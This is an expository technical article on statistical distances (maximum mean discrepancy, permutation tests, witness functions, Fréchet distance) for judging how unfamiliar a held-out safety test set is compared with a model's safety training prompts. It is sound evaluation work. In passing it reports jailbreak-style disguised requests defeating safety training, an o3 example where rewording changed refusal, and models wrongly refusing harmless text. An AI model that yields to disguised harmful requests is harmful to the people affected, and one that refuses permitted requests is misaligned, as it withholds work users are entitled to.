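# Measuring how far one set of safety prompts lies from another: distribution distances and cluster coverage

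## Two prompt sets and the question a distance should answer

A distance between two sets of prompts, the texts that users send to a language model, is a single number that measures how much the sets differ. Statisticians developed most of these distances for other purposes, such as deciding whether two samples come from the same population, and AI researchers later applied them to text. In AI safety, the two sets of most interest are the prompts a developer used to train a model to behave safely and the prompts the developer or an outside tester uses to check the result. Passing a test made of near-copies of the training prompts is a smaller achievement than passing an unfamiliar one, and a distance is an attempt to measure how unfamiliar the test was.

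### Safety training and held-out tests

Safety training teaches a language model how to respond to requests for harmful help. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example requests, with human or automated judgments of which responses are better, so that it learns to recognise and refuse harmful requests (Mazeika, Phan et al., *HarmBench*, 2024). OpenAI has since moved away from plain refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method behind GPT-5, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness and uses the product as the reward. Under either method, the model is trained on a finite list of prompts, its training set. The term also covers the prompts used to train a safety classifier, a separate and often smaller model that screens requests before the main model answers.

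*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that the makers of frontier models all kept their safety training data private, even when they released the models. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI published its *Tulu 3* (2024) training recipe in full. It lists 939,344 prompts for the first stage, of which 110,983 concern safety and other requests that the model should not simply carry out.

A held-out safety test gives the finished model prompts that the developer left out of training and counts how often the model gives a harmful answer. Those prompts may still resemble the training data, and sometimes they are in it anyway. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that when the developers of a safety classifier searched its training text after training, 21.3% of the 1,964 prompts in the Aegis-2.0 test overlapped with that text, with 176 word-for-word matches. Such searches are worth running, but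 they match strings of text, so they miss test prompts that are translations or loose paraphrases of training prompts.

More often, the two sets share no text but come from the same source. *WildTeaming at Scale* introduced a training set, WildJailbreak, and two test sets that it describes as "in-domain". *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) built its test set from the same synthetic prompts that supply most of its training data.

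A classifier can perform much better when its test prompts come from the same datasets as its training prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to spot malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The main classifier reached an AUC of 0.997 on test prompts from the same datasets (the AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one). When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. The gap arises partly because a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, which another classifier did correctly 96.6% of the time.

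Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a steeper drop in simple classifiers based on word frequencies. When the researchers shuffled nine sources together, the best of these classifiers came close to much larger models. When they reserved five whole sources for testing, none of the simple classifiers reached an F1 of 0.43, where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms.

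*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides evidence from language models themselves, but for the opposite mistake, refusing harmless text. It took harmless phrases that safety-trained models wrongly refused and rephrased them step by step to be less like the harmful training prompts, and the refusal rate fell. The result is only suggestive, because rephrasing changes more than similarity, but it fits the idea that refusal weakens as prompts become less like those in training.

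### Prompts as points, prompt sets as samples

To compare prompts by meaning, researchers first turn each one into an embedding, a vector of numbers that a separate text-encoding model produces. The encoder's training places texts with similar meanings near each other. The usual score for two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

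Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) made such comparisons practical for large sets. Comparing 10,000 sentences with one another took the earlier BERT model about 65 hours, because it had to process some 50 million pairs. Sentence-BERT computes one embedding per sentence, which cut the time to about 5 seconds.

In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used embeddings to find out what people ask chatbots. They embedded the prompts from 100,000 English conversations and sorted them into 20 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving. GPT-4 then summarised the 100 prompts nearest each centre. Five clusters were about coding and software, and three were about unsafe topics.

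Flaws in an encoder affect any distance computed from its embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed mathematically that cosine similarity can be arbitrary for some linear models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 encoders and found that no alternative improved on cosine by a useful margin for ten of them, including the small MiniLM and MPNet encoders popular for this kind of work. Cosine did poorly on the other nine, where the variation concentrates in a few directions and even unrelated sentences have similar embeddings.

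We can treat a prompt set as a sample from a distribution P, which gives every possible prompt some probability. If the developer collected prompts again, they would get different prompts of the same general kind. Two samples from P never match exactly, so a distance measure can return a value above zero even when the sets don't differ in substance. The value it returns for two random samples from one source is the sampling baseline, and any measured distance should be compared with that baseline.

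The statistics are simplest when each prompt is an independent draw, but prompts in real sets are not fully independent. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a well-known safety test, with one another. More than 45% were nearly identical to another prompt, with a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction. If prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, then n prompts are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones.

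### The public sets

Five public sets recur in research on these distances.

| Set | Size | Contents | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 prompts | Short, direct requests for help with something harmful | Golchin and Wetter |
| HarmBench | 400 text prompts, plus 110 with images | Requests that break laws or norms, 100 of them for copyrighted text | Mazeika and colleagues |
| WildJailbreak | About 262,000 prompts with responses | Direct and disguised harmful requests, and harmless look-alikes such as a question about bacteria in raw sushi | *WildTeaming at Scale* |
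| WildGuardMix | About 92,000 labelled examples | Prompts, many with responses, and labels for harm and refusal | Rao and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | One million conversations | Public chats with 25 models, with coding as the largest topic | Zheng and colleagues |

WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix are mainly used as training sets, but both come with tests that developers still use. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, reports results on both tests. AdvBench and HarmBench are tests. LMSYS-Chat-1M is often used to represent ordinary use, but it does so imperfectly. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that its users were probing and comparing models. Zheng and colleagues found potentially harmful content in about 5% of the conversations and expected the true share to be higher.

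Some of the five sets also draw on others. HarmBench modelled its standard requests partly on AdvBench. WildJailbreak's disguised requests use tricks found in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, a similar collection. WildGuardMix uses the same technique and also includes some LMSYS prompts. A small distance between two of these sets may therefore reflect this borrowing.

### The mixed set and the shifted set

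Suppose a developer has 5,000 training prompts and two candidate held-out sets of 500 prompts each. In the mixed set, 475 prompts follow the same distribution as the training prompts and 25 are unlike anything in training. These 25, the novel tail, might be elaborate role-play scenarios, whereas the training prompts were all direct requests. In the shifted set, every prompt differs only slightly from the training prompts, perhaps because the testers wrote the same kinds of request in more formal English. Plotted as embeddings, the mixed set is a cloud on top of the training cloud with a small clump elsewhere, and the shifted set is a single cloud slightly offset from the training cloud.

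With N for the distribution of novel prompts, the distribution behind the mixed set is

(1 − ε)P + εN

where ε, the tail share, is 25/500 = 0.05. The formula works as a recipe: take each prompt from N with probability 0.05, and from P otherwise. Five hundred draws would give about 25 novel prompts, typically within five either way, and the example fixes the number at exactly 25.

Failure rates combine in the same proportions. If the model gives a harmful answer to 2% of familiar prompts and 60% of novel ones, its overall failure rate is

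0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 1.9% + 3.0% = 4.9%

The novel prompts are a twentieth of the set but account for about three-fifths of the failures, and the overall failure rate of 4.9% doesn't show this. On the shifted set, a model that fails at roughly the same rate on every kind of prompt could also have a 4.9% failure rate. If the novel kind of prompt grew to 30% of what users send, the first model's failure rate would rise to 19.4%. A developer who halved that model's failures on familiar prompts would see the overall rate fall below 4%, even though the model remained just as unreliable on the novel ones.

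*WildTeaming at Scale* reports failure rates this far apart. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general instructions and only the direct requests from WildJailbreak, both harmful and harmless. It failed on 1.9% of HarmBench's requests and 57.5% of WildJailbreak's disguised ones. A comparison model trained without the safety data failed on 59.1% and 71.0%, so training on direct requests eliminated nearly all of the failures on HarmBench but only about a fifth of those on disguised requests. When the researchers added disguised requests to the training data, failures on disguised requests fell to 1.7%.

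The shifted set is not necessarily the safer of the two. Yuan and colleagues give two wordings of a technical question about igniting fireworks material remotely. Both ask for the same information, but OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious. Because two prompts can be close in meaning and get opposite responses, a distance can describe how the prompts differ but cannot replace the failure rate.

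Several common measures can give the mixed set and the shifted set the same number. Someone who sees only that number can't tell whether the test contains a few very unfamiliar prompts or five hundred slightly unfamiliar ones.

### Two directions of mismatch

Suppose a tenth of the training prompts concern copyright and the held-out set has no copyright prompts. The test leaves part of the training unchecked, but it contains only kinds of prompt the model was trained on, and the score fairly measures how the model handles those kinds. If instead the held-out set contains copyright requests and the training set has none, the test measures whether the model extends its training to something new, which is usually what a safety tester wants to know. The novel tail is an example of this second case, because it consists of test prompts with no counterpart in training.

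Many distances are symmetric, meaning that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Both copyright examples increase such a distance, and its value does not show which set has the extra material. Other measures, such as the unoccupied share, are one-directional. The unoccupied share is the fraction of clusters of held-out prompts that contain too few training prompts, so training topics missing from the test do not increase it.

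Those omitted topics still matter to anyone who wants to predict behaviour in use. Kaur gives an extreme case in which the model fails only within a region of prompts that the test almost never samples and users almost always visit. The test finds no failures, but the failure rate in use is close to 100%. Without an assumption linking test prompts to users' prompts, finding no failures in the test sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The distance between the held-out and training sets does not provide that link, because users' prompts come from a third distribution.

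Four kinds of evidence can help show whether one number can distinguish the mixed set from the shifted set. First, some measures are mathematically simple enough to calculate directly for both sets. Second, in controlled tests, researchers blend a known share of one text collection into another and record how each measure changes. Third, measurements on published safety sets show how far apart the collections that developers use are under a given encoder. The fourth and most direct kind comes from experiments in which researchers pick out the test prompts farthest from the training data and report the failure rate on those separately.

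## Maximum mean discrepancy and a small novel tail

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two prompt sets differ. It does this by comparing the average similarity of prompts from the same set with that of prompts from different sets. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) sets out the theory and builds statistical tests on it. MMD is a good measure to start with because a few lines of algebra show how it responds to a small novel tail.

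### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that gives a similarity score to any two points. It has to be symmetric and positive definite, a technical condition which guarantees that the score is an inner product (a generalised dot product) between representations of the two points in some larger space. The usual choice for embeddings is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

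The Gaussian kernel gives identical embeddings a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between embeddings grows. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. Two prompts score about 0.61 at distance σ and about 0.01 at distance 3σ. If every embedding has length 1, then ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos(x, y), so the score is an increasing function of cosine similarity.

In the larger space, the representation of a prompt x is the function k(x, ·), its similarity to every possible point. The average of these functions over a distribution P is the mean embedding of P, written μ_P. (This is a different object from the average of the embedding vectors.) MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings:

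MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

Write K(P, Q) for the average similarity between a random prompt from P and an independent random prompt from Q. Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives

MMD²(P, Q) = K(P, P) + K(Q, Q) − 2K(P, Q)

which is the average similarity within each set minus twice the average similarity across them.

The name comes from an equivalent definition. The MMD is the largest amount by which a function's mean over P can exceed its mean over Q, among all functions in the kernel's space with norm at most 1. For a Gaussian kernel, these functions vary smoothly.

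With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. Some kernels lack this property. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a degree-two polynomial kernel, which cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails.

### Estimating MMD from two samples

With m training prompts x₁, …, x_m and n held-out prompts y₁, …, y_n, the unbiased estimator is

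MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out each prompt's pairing with itself. If two samples come from the same source, the estimate averages zero over repeated sampling, so it is sometimes negative.

A biased version keeps the self-pairs and divides by m² and n². Researchers often use it. For example, *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it to compare a network's representations of clean and perturbed inputs. Self-pairs always score 1, which raises the result. Suppose two random training prompts have an average similarity of 0.62. For samples of 5,000 and 500 prompts, both drawn from the same source, the biased estimator returns about (1 − 0.62)(1/5,000 + 1/500) ≈ 0.0008. The mixed set's novel tail adds only about that much, so a reader who doesn't know which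 estimator produced a value can badly misjudge it.

### The permutation test

The permutation test finds the sampling baseline from the data themselves. For the running example it goes as follows.

1. Compute the squared MMD between the 5,000 training prompts and the 500 held-out prompts.
2. Pool all 5,500 prompts and shuffle them.
3. Label the first 5,000 "training" and the other 500 "held-out", whatever they were before, and compute the squared MMD again.
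4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose value is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

The added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones, as in the formula in *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* omits the 1, so some of its p-values are 0.000, which the paper interprets as "below 0.001". Either estimator works here because the bias is the same in every shuffle.

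The kernel scores form a 5,500 × 5,500 table, which the analyst computes once and reuses for every shuffle. This becomes slow for much larger sets. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a version of the test that runs hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power (the ability to detect a real difference).

The shuffling test is valid only if the labels are exchangeable. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) defines this to mean that permuting the labels leaves the joint distribution unchanged when the two sets share a source. Families of near-copies, like those in AdvBench, break this condition when a whole family sits in one set. Shuffling splits the families across the two sets, which makes the shuffled values too small, so the test reports differences too often. A simple fix is to shuffle each family as a block.

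### What a 5% tail does to MMD

Let Q be the distribution behind the mixed set, Q = (1 − ε)P + εN. Averages of mixtures are mixtures of averages, so

μ_Q = (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_N

Subtracting μ_P from both sides leaves μ_Q − μ_P = ε(μ_N − μ_P), and therefore

MMD(P, Q) = ε · MMD(P, N)

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² · MMD²(P, N)

The familiar 95% of the held-out set cancels out, leaving the distance to the novel prompts multiplied by their 5% share. Most software returns the squared distance, which shrinks with the square of that share.

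If MMD(P, N) is 0.6, a large distance for this kernel, a 5% novel tail gives an MMD of 0.03 and a squared MMD of 0.0009. A 1% tail gives an MMD of 0.006 and a squared MMD of 0.000036. If all 500 prompts were novel, the squared MMD would be 0.36, or 400 times the value for the 5% tail.

Whether 0.0009 is detectable depends on how much the estimate varies when the two sets share a source. Gretton and colleagues derived that null distribution. It depends on the centred kernel, which is the similarity of two prompts after subtracting each one's average similarity to P and adding back the overall average. If r is the root-mean-square value of the centred kernel over random pairs, the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate under the null is about

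√2 · r · (1/n + 1/m)

With r = 0.1, n = 500 and m = 5,000, the standard deviation under the null is 1.414 × 0.1 × 0.0022 ≈ 0.0003. The null distribution is skewed to the right, so the threshold for a test at the 5% level is between about 1.6 and 2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.0005 to 0.0006. The 5% tail's value of 0.0009 is above this threshold, but the estimate varies from sample to sample, so the test would usually, but not always, detect this tail. The 1% tail's value of 0.000036 is about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from noise.

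Adding prompts improves detection slowly. Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest detectable MMD shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so a tail one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many prompts. To detect the 1% tail as reliably as the 5% tail, the developer would need 12,500 held-out prompts and 125,000 training prompts.

A safety tester wants a measure that a few strange prompts can move, but MMD's insensitivity to them is useful to statisticians who fit models to contaminated data. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier, 2019) proves that contaminating a share ε of the data changes an MMD by at most 2ε, whatever the contaminating points are. An estimator that minimises MMD can tolerate about √n outliers among n points before they slow its convergence. For n = 500 that is about 22, slightly fewer than the 25 novel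 prompts. *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to incomplete data.

Making the novel prompts stranger doesn't help much either. Gaussian similarities lie between 0 and 1, so MMD cannot exceed √2. Once the novel prompts have almost no similarity to the training prompts, moving them further away barely changes the MMD. A 5% tail can add at most 0.05² × 2 = 0.005 to the squared MMD.

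Experiments on images are consistent with the algebra. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in a test sample, using changes that ranged from faint noise to rotations and adversarial edits. With 500 test images and the image representation that worked best for this purpose, the MMD test detected the change 70% of the time when every image was altered and 31% of the time when 10% were. Doubling the sample raised these rates to 78% and 44%. The researchers suggested that outlier detection, which looks for individual unusual points, might suit the 10% case better.

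*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) closely reproduced the *Failing Loudly* results, then tested a fast approximation to MMD on 137.5 million rows of shopping data. The approximation detected 80.4% of strong changes, with a false alarm rate of 3.2%. When the changes affected only 0.29% to 0.57% of cases, it could not reliably tell changed data from unchanged data. Neither study used prompts, and the rates depend on both the representation and the share of cases changed, so the results support the general pattern but not any particular threshold for safety sets.

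Finding no difference between two sets is weak evidence that they match. Gretton and colleagues prove this for two-sample tests in general with a simple construction. For example, Q could pick prompts at random from a list of 250,000 drawn from P. A sample of 500 from Q will contain no repeats about three times in five, and will then be an ordinary sample from P. No test on 500 prompts can therefore reliably tell P and Q apart, even though P may contain infinitely many prompts that Q cannot produce.

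### A shifted set with the same value

The shifted set can give exactly the same 0.0009. Suppose the average similarity is 0.62 between two random training prompts, 0.62 between two random novel prompts, and 0.44 between a training prompt and a novel prompt. These figures give MMD(P, N) = 0.6, as above. Moving every prompt by the same amount doesn't change the similarities within the shifted set, so only the average similarity between the training set and the shifted set has to fall to give 0.0009.

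| | Within training | Within held-out | Across sets | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | 0.6200 | 0.6029 | 0.6110 | 0.0009 |
| Shifted set | 0.6200 | 0.6200 | 0.61955 | 0.0009 |

The shift this takes is small. If the training prompts form a round Gaussian cloud that varies in nine directions, and σ is the typical distance between two prompts, then moving every held-out prompt by about 4% of that distance is enough. (Such a cloud also has an average similarity of about 0.62 and an r of about 0.1, so the figures in this example fit together.)

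An analyst who reported all three averages would have some evidence that the set was mixed, because its prompts are less alike among themselves. But a held-out set whose prompts all moved slightly and also became slightly more varied could have the same three averages.

The permutation test doesn't distinguish the two sets either. Its null distribution is nearly the same for both, so they would typically get similar p-values. A small p-value is evidence that the sets being compared have different sources, but it doesn't show whether the difference lies in 25 prompts or in 500.

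Given the upper limit of √2, an MMD of 0.03 requires a tail share of at least 0.03/√2, or about 2%. Any larger share, up to 100%, is also possible.

Some tests tolerate a small share of foreign points. The dcMMD test, which *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) describes, raises the threshold so that replacing up to a chosen fraction of the sample with arbitrary points isn't enough to cause a rejection. For a fraction of 5% and a Gaussian kernel, the addition to the MMD threshold is 2 × 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.14. Both example sets have an MMD of 0.03, far below this addition. The paper notes that the test does not account for a small shift in every point.

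### Choosing the kernel

The bandwidth determines which differences count. With a very wide kernel, every similarity is close to 1, and k(x, y) is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²). Substituting this into the formula for the squared MMD cancels everything except the means:

MMD²(P, Q) ≈ ‖mean of P − mean of Q‖² / σ²

With a wide kernel, MMD therefore compares only the centres of the two sets. If the novel prompts are centred one unit from the training centre, a 5% tail moves the held-out centre by 0.05. Moving every prompt by 0.05 in that direction would have the same effect on the centre, so at this extreme MMD cannot distinguish the mixed set from the shifted one.

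With a very narrow kernel, each prompt is similar only to itself, so the averages across different prompts approach zero, and so does the unbiased estimate. According to Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier, as the bandwidth shrinks, MMD becomes proportional to the L² distance between the two probability densities (the square root of the integrated squared difference), multiplied by a factor that vanishes faster the more dimensions the data have, and embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions.

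The common compromise is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. Gretton and colleagues used it and presented it as a rule of thumb.

Between the extremes, the best bandwidth depends on what the novel prompts look like. The calculation below uses the nine-direction cloud again and compares two values of σ, the typical distance between prompts and one-quarter of that distance. It also includes a second kind of mixed set, in which the 25 novel prompts are close variants of a single template. The number in brackets is the squared MMD divided by its null standard deviation.

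| Held-out set | σ at the typical distance | σ one-quarter as large |
|---|---|---|
| 25 novel prompts, as varied as the training prompts | 0.0009 (3) | 0.00004 (0.5) |
| 25 novel prompts, variants of one template | 0.0013 (4) | 0.0013 (14) |
| All 500 prompts shifted slightly | 0.0009 (3) | 0.00009 (1) |

The narrow kernel is far better at detecting the template because the template's variants stay similar to one another, while random pairs of training prompts lose nearly all their similarity and stop adding noise. It is worse at detecting the varied tail, whose members are no longer similar to anything. An analyst can therefore distinguish a tight group of novel prompts from a general shift by comparing results at several bandwidths. This comparison can't distinguish a varied tail from a general shift, because the signal from both weakens in much the same way at narrow bandwidths.

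An analyst can choose the kernel to increase the test's power in several ways. One is to split the data, use half to find the bandwidth with the largest ratio of squared MMD to its standard deviation, and run the test on the other half. This reduces the sample size, leaving only about 12 novel prompts in each half of the mixed set. Another is to compute the test at many bandwidths and take the strongest result, provided that every shuffle repeats the same search so that the p-value accounts for the number of attempts. A third is to add kernels together, which is valid because the sum of two kernels is a kernel, and its squared MMD is the sum of the two squared MMDs.

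*Bellman Contraction under MMD* notes that squared MMD values are not comparable across kernels, so it compares kernels by the power of a permutation test. Similarly, published MMD values between safety sets mean little without the encoder, kernel and bandwidth.

A close relative of MMD, energy distance, has no bandwidth to choose. Gábor Székely introduced it in 1985. Its square is

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

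where E denotes an average, X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. This has the same form as the squared MMD, with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed. Distances have no ceiling unless the embeddings do, so very remote prompts can count for more than they do under a Gaussian kernel. The tail share still enters as ε², by the same cancellation. (Some optimal transport distances fall only in proportion to ε.)

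### Locating the tail with the witness function

There is a good reply to the complaint that MMD hides the novel tail. The calculation that produces the distance also produces a score for every prompt. The function that attains the largest difference in means is the witness function, and up to a constant it has a simple form. With the sign chosen so that high values point to the held-out set, the witness score of a prompt t is

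f(t) = (average similarity of t to the held-out prompts) − (average similarity of t to the training prompts)

A positive score means the held-out set is more concentrated around t than the training set. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that have equal means and variances. The Laplace has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and the witness function changes sign where one density overtakes the other.

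In the mixed set, the familiar prompts cancel as before and the score becomes ε times the difference between t's average similarity to N and its average similarity to P. With the similarities assumed earlier, a typical novel prompt scores 0.05 × (0.62 − 0.44) = 0.009 and a typical familiar one scores 0.05 × (0.44 − 0.62) = −0.009. The squared MMD is the average score over the held-out set minus the average over the training set:

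[0.95 × (−0.009) + 0.05 × 0.009] − (−0.009) = 0.0009

The gap in witness scores between novel and familiar prompts is 0.018, twenty times the squared MMD, because the gap shrinks in proportion to ε and the squared MMD in proportion to ε². Sampling noise adds about r√(1/n + 1/m) ≈ 0.005 to each prompt's score, so the 25 novel prompts should mostly rank at the top. The shifted set's scores instead form one continuous spread, higher on the side towards which the prompts moved. A histogram of witness scores can therefore distinguish two sets that have identical MMDs.

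For a 1% tail the gap would be 0.0036, less than the noise, so the ranking would be unreliable. The witness function also finds groups of similar unfamiliar prompts much better than isolated ones, because a prompt unlike everything in both sets has almost no similarity to either and scores near zero however novel it is. When scoring the held-out prompts, it is best to exclude each one's similarity to itself, which would otherwise give every held-out prompt a small advantage over the training prompts.

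Rabanser and colleagues were more doubtful, writing that their framework could not decide whether a single sample was out of distribution. When they tried to find the samples most responsible for a small p-value, the results were unremarkable. They did get useful examples by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart and ranking samples by its confidence. The witness function provides a similar ranking without training a classifier, but neither ranking has a natural cut-off between novel and familiar samples.

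Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, used the witness function to compare real data with data generated by a statistical model. They showed on synthetic examples that the function can identify where the model misrepresents the data most.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, applied it to summarising large datasets. Their method, MMD-critic, picks a small set of typical examples, called prototypes, and then a set of "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes fail to represent. Jitkrittum (2017) set out the steps in a talk on the paper. The algorithm adds prototypes one at a time, choosing whichever example most reduces the MMD between the prototypes and the full dataset. It then computes the witness function between the dataset and the prototypes and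 selects as criticisms the points where its absolute value is largest. A further term, the log determinant of the criticisms' kernel matrix, rewards variety, so that the criticisms aren't mostly near-copies of one unusual example. On photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and dogs in costumes.

A safety tester can use the training set in place of the prototypes, choose criticisms from the held-out set, and keep only those with high positive scores. This gives a short, varied list of test prompts that the training set represents poorly. A person can read the list, and the tester can measure the failure rate on it separately. The variety term matters because safety tests contain many near-duplicates.

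The evidence that such lists help people is weak. In the pilot study that Jitkrittum reproduced, four participants sorted animal photographs into groups. They were correct 87.5% of the time after seeing prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with a random selection. With so few participants and standard deviations of 20 to 41 percentage points, the difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance.

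## Fréchet distance between embedded prompt sets

The Fréchet embedding distance fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each prompt set and measures how much the two Gaussians differ in centre and spread. It responds more strongly than MMD to some rare kinds of prompts that appear in only one set. However, two very different sets can have the same centre and spread, and with only a few hundred prompts, most of the measured distance can be sampling error.

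### From probability theory to prompt embeddings

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published a paper on the distance between two probability distributions in 1957. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the proposal to Fréchet's friend Paul Lévy. The idea is to pair draws from one distribution with draws from the other so that partners are as close as possible, then measure the gap that remains. The best pairing is usually hard to compute, but for two Gaussians there is a formula:

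d²(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½)

Here μ_P is the ordinary average of the embedding vectors, not the kernel mean embedding used for MMD. The covariance matrix Σ_P records how the coordinates vary, alone and together, and Tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the squared gap between the centres. The trace term compares the spreads, and is zero when the two covariances are equal. In one dimension the formula becomes

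d² = (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)²

so the spread term compares standard deviations, not variances.

Heusel and colleagues introduced the formula to image generation in 2017. They passed real and generated images through Inception, an image-classification network, took 2,048 numbers per image from one of its late layers, and fitted a Gaussian to each set. The distance between the two Gaussians, called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), became the standard score for image generators. Researchers report the squared distance d², and all the figures below are also squared distances.

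Researchers apply the formula to text by replacing Inception with a text encoder. *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (Kour, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) tests the distance on sentence embeddings alongside seven other measures. *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a toolkit for checking how closely synthetic medical and legal documents resemble real ones. Both papers still call it FID, although neither uses an Inception network to compute it.

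### What a 5% tail does to the centre and the spread

Let Δ = μ_N − μ_P be the gap between the centre of the novel prompts and the centre of the training prompts. The mixed set has the distribution (1 − ε)P + εN, so its centre is

μ_Q = μ_P + εΔ

Its covariance has a part from the variation within each group and a part from the gap between the groups. The familiar group's centre is εΔ from the overall centre, and the novel group's is (1 − ε)Δ from it. Weighting the squares of these gaps by the group shares gives (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε), and therefore

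Σ_Q = (1 − ε)Σ_P + εΣ_N + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term stretches the held-out cloud towards the novel prompts.

Suppose the training and novel prompts both have variance 1 along a single axis, and Δ = 4. With ε = 0.05, the centre moves by 0.2, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The variance rises to 1 + 0.0475 × 16 = 1.76, so the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.327, which contributes 0.327² ≈ 0.107. The total is about 0.147.

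The shifted set gets the same score if every prompt moves by 0.383 along this axis, because 0.383² is also about 0.147. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether 25 prompts are four standard deviations away or all 500 are about 0.4 standard deviations away.

Now suppose that neither the training prompts nor the novel ones vary along the axis at all. The centre still contributes ε²Δ² = 0.04. The standard deviation rises from 0 to √0.76, so the spread term contributes the whole 0.76:

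ε²Δ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ² = εΔ² = 0.8

In this direction the distance falls in proportion to ε, whereas the squared MMD always falls in proportion to ε². The table shows the change from one scaling to the other, with Δ = 4 and equal variances for the training and novel prompts.

| Variance along the axis | d² for a 5% tail | d² for a 1% tail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.003 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 20 |
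| 0.25 | 0.295 | 0.021 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.645 | 0.098 | 7 |
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 5 |

(Working on one axis at a time is exact when the novel prompts lie along one of the training cloud's principal directions and have the same covariance as the training prompts.)

The change comes from the square root that turns variance into standard deviation. Adding 0.76 to a variance raises its square root a great deal if the variance is near zero, but barely changes it if the variance is large. The distance is therefore most sensitive to novelty in directions where the training prompts hardly vary.

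If all the training prompts are in English, they barely vary along the direction that separates English from other languages, so 25 held-out prompts in Zulu would raise the distance sharply. If the training prompts already cover many kinds of crime, 25 prompts about a new kind would raise it much less, because they probably lie in directions where the training prompts vary widely. The model might still handle the Zulu prompts well and the new crime badly, since the size of the increase depends on how the training prompts are spread and not on the model.

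The distance also keeps growing as the novel prompts move away. In the example with variance 1, doubling Δ to 8 raises the total from 0.147 to 1.18, whereas a Gaussian-kernel MMD would level off. Encoders that give every embedding length 1 limit this growth, because no two points can then be more than 2 apart.

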